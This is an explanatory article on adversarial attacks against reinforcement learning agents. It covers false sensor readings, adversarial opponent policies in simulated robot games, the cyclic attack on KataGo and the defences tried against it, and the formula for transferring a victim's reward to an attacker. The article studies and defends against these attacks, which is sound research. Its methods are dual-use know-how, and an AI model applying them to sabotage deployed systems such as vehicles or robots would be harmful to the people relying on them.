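# Reward transfer from a victim's transitions to an adversarial policy in reinforcement learning

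## Victims, attackers and decision processes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a reward. Researchers have used it to train agents that play Atari games and Go, handle objects with robot arms and steer cars. An agent that performs well can still fail badly when somebody tampers with what it observes. One way to find out how badly is to train a second program, an adversarial policy, to make the first one fail or behave in some chosen way. The second program also learns by trial and error, so it needs a reward too. Reward transfer is the step of deriving that reward from its natural source, what happens to the first program.

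### A robot in a corridor

For example, a delivery robot might work in a corridor of five cells. It carries a parcel for an office whose door is at cell 4, and cell 5 is next to an open stairwell. At each step the robot can move one cell left or right, or put the parcel down, which ends the run.

The cell where the robot stands is the *state*, s, and what it does there is the *action*, a. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. On a wet floor, a move right from cell 2 might reach cell 3 nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot in cell 2. In this example the wheels never slip, which keeps the arithmetic short. Each step also has a numerical *reward*, R(s, a, s′). The reward is −1 for a move, 10 for putting the parcel down at the office door, and −5 for leaving it on the floor in cells 1 to 3. Leaving it in cell 5 has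 a reward of −50, because it falls down the stairs.

What the robot should care about is the whole run, and the usual measure of that is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, here 0.9. If a robot starts in cell 2, moves right twice and then delivers, it collects rewards of −1, −1 and +10, for a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

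A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. This robot's policy, which is optimal in this corridor, is to always move right in cells 1 to 3, put the parcel down in cell 4, and move left in cell 5.

States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor together form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, if they satisfy the *Markov property*, which requires the next state and the reward to depend only on the present state and action, not on the robot's earlier route. If the battery could run down along the way and a flat battery stopped the wheels, the cell number would no longer be enough to predict the next state, and the state would have to include the battery's charge.

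There are many ways to learn a good policy from experience. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, set out one of the simplest, Q-learning. The program keeps a table Q(s, a) of the return it expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves the entry a little towards what it has just experienced:

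Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. The rule uses only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It doesn't require the transition probabilities or a description of the mechanism that produces them, which could include another agent.

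### The victim, the attacker and the perturbation set

The *victim* is the agent under attack, here the robot with its finished policy π. The *attacker* is a policy, ν, that somebody trains to make the victim fail or behave in a chosen way. In the corridor, the attacker controls the robot's position sensor. When the robot is in the true state s, the attacker shows it a false state ŝ. The robot chooses its action as if it were in ŝ, but the action takes effect from s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same arrangement with a car whose GPS is slightly off. The error doesn't move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong place and can hit a wall.

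The problem would be trivial if the attacker could show the victim anything, so Zhang and colleagues restrict the attacker to a *perturbation set* B(s), the states it may show when the true state is s. In the corridor, B(s) contains the true cell and its immediate neighbours, so B(4) is {3, 4, 5}. For an agent that works from images, B(s) is usually the set of images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. When the victim acts on what the attacker shows it, the resulting behaviour is called the *composite policy*, π∘ν.

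A *reward-minimising attack* tries to make the victim's return as low as possible. A *behaviour-targeted attack* tries to make the victim act like a policy the attacker has chosen, largely regardless of the victim's own reward. For instance, the attacker may want the victim to always leave the parcel in cell 3, where an accomplice is waiting.

### What the attacker knows

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to the victim. An attacker with *white-box* access knows the victim's network and its parameters, so it can calculate how any change to the input would change the output. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the victim's inputs and the resulting actions. With *no-box* access, it sees only the inputs.

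*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) points out that a victim's own developers are the people who most often have white-box access to it, and argues that white-box methods therefore help those who debug a system more than those who attack it. The exception is a system whose developers publish its parameters.

Even a no-box attacker usually trains with the victim running, so it can observe the effect of each false reading. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead prepares from recordings of the task, which need not show the victim, and tests its false readings on its own models. It does not interact with the real victim until the attack begins.

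### Frozen and learning victims

The robot's policy stays the same throughout the attack. A victim like this is *frozen*. Whenever it sees cell 3, it responds with the same action, or with the same probabilities over actions. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this in its definition of a state perturbation attack, which takes place at the test stage, when the victim already has a well-trained policy. Because the victim doesn't change, the attacker can practise. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat repeated episodes as a series of new victims that all follow the same policy, so whatever the attacker learned from one victim still applies to the next.

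A victim that is still learning may respond differently to the reading "cell 3" from one day to the next, depending on what has happened to it in between. The true cell alone is then not enough to predict what follows, so the Markov property fails unless the attacker includes what the victim has learned so far in the state. An attacker can also poison such a victim by corrupting what it learns from, as in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

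### Attacking one step at a time

The first attacks on trained agents involved no planning. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained agents on four Atari games with three learning algorithms and then attacked them with a technique from image recognition, the fast gradient sign method. The agent's network turns the screen image x into a weight for each action. Let y be the action with the most weight, and let J(θ, x, y) be a loss that grows as a network with parameters θ moves its weight away from y. The gradient of J with respect to x shows, pixel by pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. The attacker then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it:

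η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The attacker adds a perturbation η to the image, which makes the agent less likely to take the action it would otherwise have taken. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a size limit ε of 0.001 was enough to cut the score by half or more in many cases, although storing the image in the usual 8 bits erases a change that small. Under a different size limit, which allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation in one game of Pong added a fake ball below the real one.

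Huang and colleagues also tested what they call a black-box attack, though they use the term in a different sense. Their attacker has no access to the victim's internals, but it can train a substitute on the same game and use that to compute the perturbation. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but they still reduced the victim's performance in most games.

The loss in the formula for η depends on the network and the current image, with no term for the next state, the reward, or the victim's later actions. Huang and colleagues assume that the victim's preferred action is a good one, and treat preventing it as sufficient harm.

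The corridor example shows what this misses. An attacker that tries only to minimize the next reward can do nothing in cell 2, because the robot moves right whether it reads 1, 2 or 3. In cell 3, the attacker makes the robot read 4, so the robot puts the parcel down on the floor, which brings a penalty of 5 and ends the run. An attack that only aims to stop the robot from taking its preferred action would do the same.

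An attacker that looks ahead passes up the chance in cell 3 and shows the robot its true position. When the robot arrives at the office door, the attacker shows it cell 3, and the robot rolls one cell too far, into cell 5. If the attacker stopped there, the robot would read cell 5, turn round and deliver the parcel two steps late. But the attacker shows it cell 4, and the robot lets go of the parcel beside the stairwell.

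| Attack | What the robot does, starting in cell 2 | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moves right twice, delivers | −1, −1, +10 | 6.2 |
| A single false reading, in cell 4 | Overshoots the door, comes back, delivers | −1, −1, −1, −1, +10 | 3.1 |
| One step at a time | Moves right, leaves the parcel in cell 3 | −1, −5 | −5.5 |
| Looking ahead | Moves right three times, drops the parcel in cell 5 | −1, −1, −1, −50 | −39.2 |

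Every attacker in the table can alter the same sensor, with the same limit of one cell. The robot has no neural network, only a short list of which action to take in each position. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, found the same thing in a small grid world, where the agent also had no network. Their attacker repeatedly sent the agent into a trap by shifting its observed position by one cell at a time.

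Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, consider a more practical case, in which an attacker wants a self-driving car to stop. A cautious car slows down and then halts for a single fake obstacle. If its makers have tuned it to keep moving, it drives round the obstacle, and the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. The attacker's best action while the car is keeping its lane can even depend on sensors that the car does not use for lane keeping, because those sensors affect how easy it will be to stop later. Choi and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs an *attack policy*, a rule that assigns an attack to every state the victim may be in. The problem is simpler only in two extreme cases. A single deception is enough if the goal is one step away, and an attacker that controls every action need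 only find the shortest path.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call attacks without foresight "myopic" and prove that several common types can miss the strongest attack. The difference in damage can be large in practice. Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked a simulated four-legged robot that scored 5,687 without an attack. An attack that changed the robot's action as much as possible at each step reduced the score to 1,759. An attacker trained to lower the whole return, with the same limit on perturbation size, reduced it to −872, and the robot walked the wrong way.

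Myopic attacks are still dangerous, and they sometimes outperform attacks that plan ahead. Sun and colleagues found that the myopic method of Huang and colleagues lowered one Pong agent's score from its usual 21 to −10. A trained attacker that had to generate a whole false image at every step lowered it only to 20, because it had not learned a good attack in the training time available. Planning ahead makes a stronger attack possible, but the attacker still has to learn it.

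Some early attacks took future steps into account without training an attacker. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) describes one that lowers scores significantly by attacking at only a quarter of the time steps. Another attack in the same paper uses video prediction and planning to lure the agent to a chosen state. It succeeded within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three of five games. Planning is also useful against victims with memory. According to *CIVA* (2026), agents that carry a running summary of past images tend to smooth out isolated noise, so attacks that treat each frame separately have difficulty building up an effect.

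### The victim as part of the environment

An attack whose benefit comes several steps later is a sequential decision problem, which reinforcement learning can solve. The corridor already contains an agent, the victim robot, so we fix the robot's policy and treat the robot as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's state is the robot's true cell, and its action is the reading it shows the robot. The robot responds to the reading and moves to a new cell. Because its policy is fixed, the probability of each new cell depends only on the current cell and the reading. The Markov property therefore holds, and the result is an ordinary decision process in which the attacker is the agent. We call this the *constructed process*.

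The attacker still needs a reward, which it derives from its *goal function*, a score for each of the victim's transitions. For plain sabotage, the score is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so if the robot receives −50 for the parcel on the stairs, the attacker scores 50. An attacker that wanted the parcel left in cell 3 would give that outcome a high score instead. The attacker chooses only the reading, and a victim that acts partly at random may respond to it in several ways. The attacker's reward, called the *transferred reward*, is therefore the expected score given the reading it showed and the state that followed.

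Q-learning or any other standard method can then train the attacker. Venkatesh and colleagues, for example, freeze a defender and train a DQN to attack it. The attacker only has to run the victim and record what happens, which is why the 2021 attack by Zhang and colleagues needs no gradients from the victim's network. McMahan and colleagues point out that an attacker that knows both the environment and the victim's policy can skip the learning and calculate the best attack directly. In the corridor, this takes a few lines of arithmetic, working backwards from the stairwell.

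The papers have no common name for the constructed process. McMahan and colleagues call it a "meta-MDP", Choi and colleagues call it an "induced MDP", and Sun and colleagues call their variant a "Policy Adversary MDP". Yamabe and colleagues refer only to an MDP specially constructed for the attack.

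## An opponent trained to beat a frozen player

The attacker in the corridor could change the robot's position reading, but most attackers can't directly alter what a victim observes. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't edit the pixels in its camera image. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could make a victim fail just by acting in the same environment. Their attacker is the victim's opponent in a game, and the victim's sensors work perfectly.

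### From two players to one

A *two-player Markov game* extends the decision process to two agents. In each state s, the victim chooses an action a and the attacker chooses an action b. The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b). Each player has its own reward. The attacker's reward, R̄(s, a, b, s′), serves as the goal function, which can now depend on the attacker's action as well as the victim's. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an attacker that maximises its own reward carries out a reward-minimising attack.

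Once the victim is frozen, its action in state s comes from fixed probabilities π(a | s), and the attacker can average over them:

p̂(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, b)

The left-hand side no longer depends on the victim's action, so it is the transition probability of a one-player process. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) writes out this sum. Gleave and colleagues leave the victim's action as a random draw inside the transition function, which is equivalent.

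The victim's action also enters the reward:

R̂(s, b, s′) = R̄(s, a, b, s′), with a drawn from π(· | s)

The victim's action used in the reward must be the same draw that produced s′. The reward can therefore vary even when s, b and s′ are all known, because different victim actions may lead to the same s′. Averaging over those actions would make the reward a fixed function of s, b and s′. The experiments of Gleave and colleagues don't need this averaging, because their attacker is rewarded only for the result of the game, regardless of which actions the victim took.

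For example, a penalty kicker might aim left 70% of the time when the goalkeeper stands in the middle, and aim right 90% of the time when the goalkeeper leans left. If a dive to the correct side always saves the shot, diving left from the middle saves 70% of shots, and leaning left before diving right saves 90%. Given enough penalties, ordinary reinforcement learning would find the second plan. A false sensor reading changes the victim's action in the same step, whereas the goalkeeper has to change the real state and wait for the kicker to respond.

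Gleave and colleagues give the attacker black-box access to the victim and unlimited games against it. Even an attacker that knows the game's physics exactly doesn't know p̂, because the sum that defines p̂ includes the victim's policy π, which the attacker can't see, so it has to learn from play.

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's best possible return in the constructed process is also the victim's worst case. A trained attacker's return is therefore a lower bound on what the strongest possible opponent could achieve. If the attacker wins 86% of games, the strongest opponent wins at least 86%. A failed attack doesn't show that the victim is safe, because a better attacker may still exist.

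### Four games between simulated robots

The victims were simulated robots from a public collection, trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty against another. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants are wrestling matches, the first between humanoids and the second between four-legged robots. Each robot senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

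Gleave and colleagues trained their attackers with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 20 million steps. That is less than 3% of the victims' training, and it took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it also beat most of its victims more often than normal opponents did.

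The attacker can't use this approach in Sumo Humans, where a wrestler that falls over loses, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best normal opponent. It did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what they observe, since a humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers and an ant's only 15. Two body types are weak evidence for this, especially as a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple anyway.

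The formula for p̂ doesn't quite fit three of the four games because it assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current state. The victims in Kick and Defend and both sumo games were recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. They can act differently in identical positions, depending on earlier observations, and the attacker can't observe their memory. The argument that the attacker faces an ordinary one-player process therefore doesn't apply to these victims, though PPO still found strong attacks on some of them. It does apply to the runner in You Shall Not Pass, which had no memory and was the victim in the 86% result.

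### Hiding the attacker from the victim

To test whether the attacker was winning simply by being a good player, Gleave and colleagues created a "masked" victim that always saw its opponent in a typical starting position. Masking hurt the runner against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games against the masked runner and 47% against the runner that could see. But masking helped against the attacker, and the masked runner won 99% of those games. The attacker had been winning because of what the runner saw, since the attacker's body on the ground was no real obstacle.

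Gleave and colleagues used opponents that moved at random or not at all to test whether the attacker's posture worked just because it was strange. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone isn't enough there. In Kick and Defend they won between 30% and 50%, so part of the attacker's success in that game may need no training.

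Gleave and colleagues then tried to repair the runner by training it further against the attacker. The attacker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. A second version, trained against both opponents, kept more of its skill, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the repair. When Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the repaired runners, these won at least as often as the original attacker had, now by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The repair seems to have removed the original weakness, since the new attackers had to make physical contact.

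### Learning to imitate the victim

Gleave and colleagues train an attacker that learns about the victim only by playing against it. Bui and colleagues argue that this knowledge may not carry over to new situations. They train a third network, an imitator, to predict what the victim would do, and the attacker learns from the imitator as well as from the victim.

The imitator trains against another network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from recordings of the victim. Because there are few recordings early in training, Bui and colleagues also train the imitator to keep the attacker's return low. The imitator then behaves like a somewhat stronger version of the victim, which gives the attacker harder practice.

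A difficulty is that the recordings depend on the attacker, whose policy changes throughout. Bui and colleagues prove a limit on how much this matters. If the attacker's policy changes from ν to ν′, the victim's expected return changes by at most

C · maxₛ √D(ν(· | s) ‖ ν′(· | s))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant C is γH√(2 ln 2)/(1 − γ), and H is the largest return, positive or negative, that the victim can expect from any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, C is about 117 times H, so the guarantee is informative only once the attacker has almost stopped changing. In tests on the same four games, Bui and colleagues report significantly more wins and draws for their attackers than for those of earlier methods.

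### Attacking a superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a much stronger player had such weaknesses too, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely.

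KataGo learned by self-play. Its network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. Before moving, the program usually also runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The number of positions it explores per move is called the number of *visits*. With 4,096 visits, the version that Wang and colleagues attacked was already much stronger than the best human players.

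The rules involve no chance, so once the attacker has moved, the only uncertainty in the constructed process is the victim's reply. The transition probability p̂(s′ | s, b) is the probability that π gives to the reply that leads to s′. An attacker that knows the rules and can look up π in any position therefore has a complete model of its environment and can use it to plan ahead.

Wang and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's network on any position, including positions that occur only in the attacker's own search, and read off the move probabilities. The attacker can't see the weights or compute gradients. They call this "gray-box" access. A black-box attacker would see the victim's moves only in the games it played against the victim. The frozen victim gives both attackers the same decision process, but the gray-box attacker can plan with a model of it.

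The attacker is built on KataGo's own training method but searches with a modified algorithm, *Adversarial MCTS*. Search in normal self-play models the opponent as choosing moves the way the program itself does, which would be a serious mistake against a victim with a particular weakness. In the modified search, the attacker picks promising moves on its own turns and draws moves from the victim's network on the victim's turns. This model is exact for a victim that doesn't search, but it underestimates one that does, because search usually makes a victim stronger than its network alone. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs the victim's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the attacker's computation by the victim's search budget. The simpler version was good enough for the main results.

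The attacker trained against the real, frozen victim and learned only from its own turns. At first it played at random and would have lost every game to a strong opponent, so it would have learned little from a win-or-lose reward. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against early, weaker versions of KataGo, moved to stronger ones as it improved, and finally increased the amount of search.

The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. A simple rule against passing too early stopped the attack completely.

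Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the version with this rule, and it found a more serious weakness, the "cyclic" attack. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds and captures the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

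This attacker won all 1,000 games against the original KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, an impractical amount that takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the attacker used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

As with the robots, the question is whether the attacker exploits its victim or is simply a better player. Human amateurs beat it, although they would have no chance against KataGo, and Wang and colleagues treat this circular ranking as the sign of a real exploit. Humans can also learn the attack. One team member, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. In ordinary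 play, the human needs the extra stones. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, had a two-stone advantage when, in July 2026, he became the first player to win an official game against KataGo.

The trained attacker is less adaptable than the human expert. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead learn to imitate its victim, as Bui and colleagues do, which would require only black-box access. They expect learning the imitation to take a very large number of games.

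### Defending Go programs

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 test games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

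*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, each against newly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's own continued training on attack positions. The second ran for nine rounds, and in each round the victim trained against the latest attacker, then the attacker trained against the improved victim. The third was a new program trained with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

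Every defence failed. The table shows results at 65,536 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the research organisation FAR.AI's website.

| Defended program | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | 56% |
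| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% |

The programs differ in strength and faced different attackers, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The May 2024 network, for instance, had been trained on more attacks than its predecessor but lost more often because the attacker it faced was better suited to it.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the cyclic one, with rings or inner groups of a different size or shape. People hardly notice these differences, but training on one variation gave the networks little protection against the next. One attacker instead led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from taking a stone back. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper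 search.

The defences did make attacks harder. Against the victim from the nine-round procedure, an attacker trained with less than 5% of the victim's computation won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually make a program robust.

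Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too. They think self-play remains a likely explanation, since a program that plays only itself may never have to learn to judge such rings.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, give some reason to doubt both conclusions. They trained two networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and the other with both convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, from openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70%, so it had the weakness without any self-play. The mixed network lost 24%, so architecture does seem to make a difference. However, Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed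 network, and new attackers still defeated KataGo after it had learned to beat the original one.

KataGo's developers still regard large groups as a weak point. An April 2025 note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page warns that Go networks in general play unusually badly when very large groups are at stake, and that a very small network may do so even more. KataGo itself adopted transformers in 2026. The announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but it does not report a test against an attacker trained to beat the new networks.

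## False observations and the reward formula

In the last section's games, the attacker changed only the real state, whereas the delivery robot's attacker changes only the victim's sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues (2020) formalized this second kind of attack as the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP) and proved that finding the best attack on a frozen victim is an ordinary decision problem. Their proof also yields an exact formula for the transferred reward.

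### One step under attack

An SA-MDP is a Markov decision process with a perturbation set B(s) for every state. Each step has three parts:

1. The attacker sees the true state s and picks a false state ŝ from B(s).
2. The victim sees only ŝ and picks action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
3. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

All the damage comes from the victim's choice of action, because the attacker can't change how the environment responds to it.

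Zhang and colleagues consider only reward-minimising attacks, but the derivation does not depend on that choice. The formulas below use a general goal function R̄(s, a, s′).

### The two formulas

As with a frozen opponent in a game, averaging over the victim's choice gives the transition probabilities of the constructed process:

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

In a game, the attacker's action changed the environment's response, p, whereas here it changes the victim's response, π.

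The transferred reward averages the score over the actions the victim might have taken, given the state that followed. The probability that the victim picks a and the environment then moves to s′ is π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a), so the average is

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R̄(s, a, s′) / Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

The denominator is p̂(s′ | s, ŝ). If it is zero, the transition never happens, and R̂ can have any value there.

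For example, suppose a victim in state s can go left or right. Left leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a trap with probability 0.1. Right leads to the goal with probability 0.2 and to the trap with probability 0.8. The attacker scores 1 if the victim lands in the trap, plus 0.5 whenever the victim goes right. When the attacker shows a certain false state ŝ, the victim goes left with probability 0.3. Four things can happen:

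| Victim's action and outcome | Probability | Attacker's score |
|---|---|---|
| Left, goal | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0 |
| Left, trap | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 1 |
| Right, goal | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Right, trap | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 1.5 |

The two trap rows give p̂(trap) = 0.03 + 0.56 = 0.59, and the two goal rows give p̂(goal) = 0.41. The transferred rewards are

R̂(trap) = (0.03 × 1 + 0.56 × 1.5) / 0.59 ≈ 1.475

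R̂(goal) = (0.27 × 0 + 0.14 × 0.5) / 0.41 ≈ 0.171

R̂(trap) is close to 1.5 because a victim in the trap almost certainly went right. The expected reward for showing ŝ is 0.59 × 1.475 + 0.41 × 0.171 = 0.94. A direct count gives the same number. The victim lands in the trap 59% of the time, which contributes 0.59, and goes right 70% of the time, which adds 0.35.

If the attacker shows the true state instead, the victim goes left with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05, and it lands in the trap with probability 0.135. The expected score is 0.135 + 0.025 = 0.16. The false reading gives the attacker almost six times that score, at least for this one step.

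### Why the returns are equal

The match between 0.94 and 0.94 holds for every attacker and every goal function. In the constructed process, the expected reward for showing ŝ in state s is the sum of p̂ × R̂ over all next states. The denominator of R̂ cancels against p̂:

Σₛ′ p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = Σₛ′ Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R̄(s, a, s′)

The right-hand side is the expected score for the same step in the original process, by the law of total expectation. If we average the scores for each outcome and then weight those averages by how often each outcome occurs, we get the overall average.

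The next state also has the same distribution in both processes, because p̂ is the probability that the attacked victim moves to s′. If the two processes start alike, they therefore have the same distribution over states at every step. The expected score at each step is then equal, and so is the expected discounted sum. When the goal function is the negative of the victim's reward, the attacker's return is the negative of the victim's return under attack.

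Every attacker has the same expected return in both processes, so the best attacker in one is also the best in the other. Standard results about finite decision processes then imply that some deterministic attacker is best from every starting state, so choosing false readings at random has no advantage. Attackers that also want to avoid detection are an exception. For attacks that alter the victim's actions rather than its observations, *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) finds that the best stealthy attack generally has to be random.

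An attacker that knows both p and π can calculate the best attack from the equation

V(s) = max Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R̄(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the attacker's best possible return from s and the maximum is over the false states ŝ in B(s). Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to the answer, since each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ.

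We can calculate what each cell in the corridor is worth to the attacker by working backwards from cell 5. When the robot is in cell 5, the attacker shows it cell 4, the robot drops the parcel by the stairs, and the attacker scores 50. When the robot is in cell 4, the attacker shows it cell 3 and gets 1 for the extra move plus 0.9 × 50, or 46. Cell 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 46 = 42.4 if the attacker lets the robot pass, but 5 if it makes the robot drop the parcel there. Cell 2 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 42.4, about 39.2, which is the victim's loss in the earlier table.

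As with the recurrent victims in the last section, the proof covers a victim with memory only if the attacker's state includes that memory.

### Learning from individual scores

Most attackers don't know p or π, so they can't calculate R̂, but they can instead record the score R̄(s, a, s′) for what the victim did at each step. In the example, an attacker whose victim lands in the trap records 1.5 most of the time and 1 occasionally, and the average approaches 1.475 over many trials. Q-learning moves each table entry only a little towards the latest experience, so it averages the scores as it learns. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also estimate averages over many samples. Using individual scores adds noise, which may slow training, but it doesn't change which attack is best.

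The attack algorithm in Zhang and colleagues (2021) uses this shortcut. After every step, it stores the true state, the attacker's perturbation, the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the next true state. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains the attacker's policy on this data.

### Keeping the attacker within its limits

The constructed process must stop the attacker from showing false states outside B(s). In their proof, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any state but give it a large negative reward, C, for choosing one outside this set.

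The size of C matters, because a forbidden reading might put the victim in a position that pays off for the rest of the run. Let R_min and R_max be the attacker's lowest and highest possible scores for one step. After breaking the rule once, the attacker can receive at most R_max at every later step, for a return of C + γR_max/(1 − γ). An attacker that always obeys gets at least R_min/(1 − γ). Cheating is never worthwhile if the first return is below the second, which means that

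C < (R_min − γR_max) / (1 − γ)

Zhang and colleagues write this bound in terms of the victim's rewards, so their signs are reversed. In the corridor, the attacker's scores range from −10 for a delivery to 50 for a parcel on the stairs, and γ is 0.9, so C must be below (−10 − 45) / 0.1 = −550 to satisfy the bound. A value that low is safe for any process with the same range of scores. A much smaller penalty would be enough in the corridor, because a forbidden reading has no advantage there over the permitted ones.

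Penalties this large can make learning unstable. The 2021 algorithm avoids them by having the attacker output a perturbation Δ and then moving s + Δ to the nearest point in B(s). If B(s) allows each number in the observation to change by at most ε, the algorithm reduces any larger change to ε.

### When only the transition matters

The formula for R̂ becomes much simpler if the goal function depends only on where the victim was and where it went. R̄(s, s′) is then the same for every action, so it moves outside the sum, and what remains in the numerator cancels with the denominator:

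R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = R̄(s, s′) Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) / Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) = R̄(s, s′)

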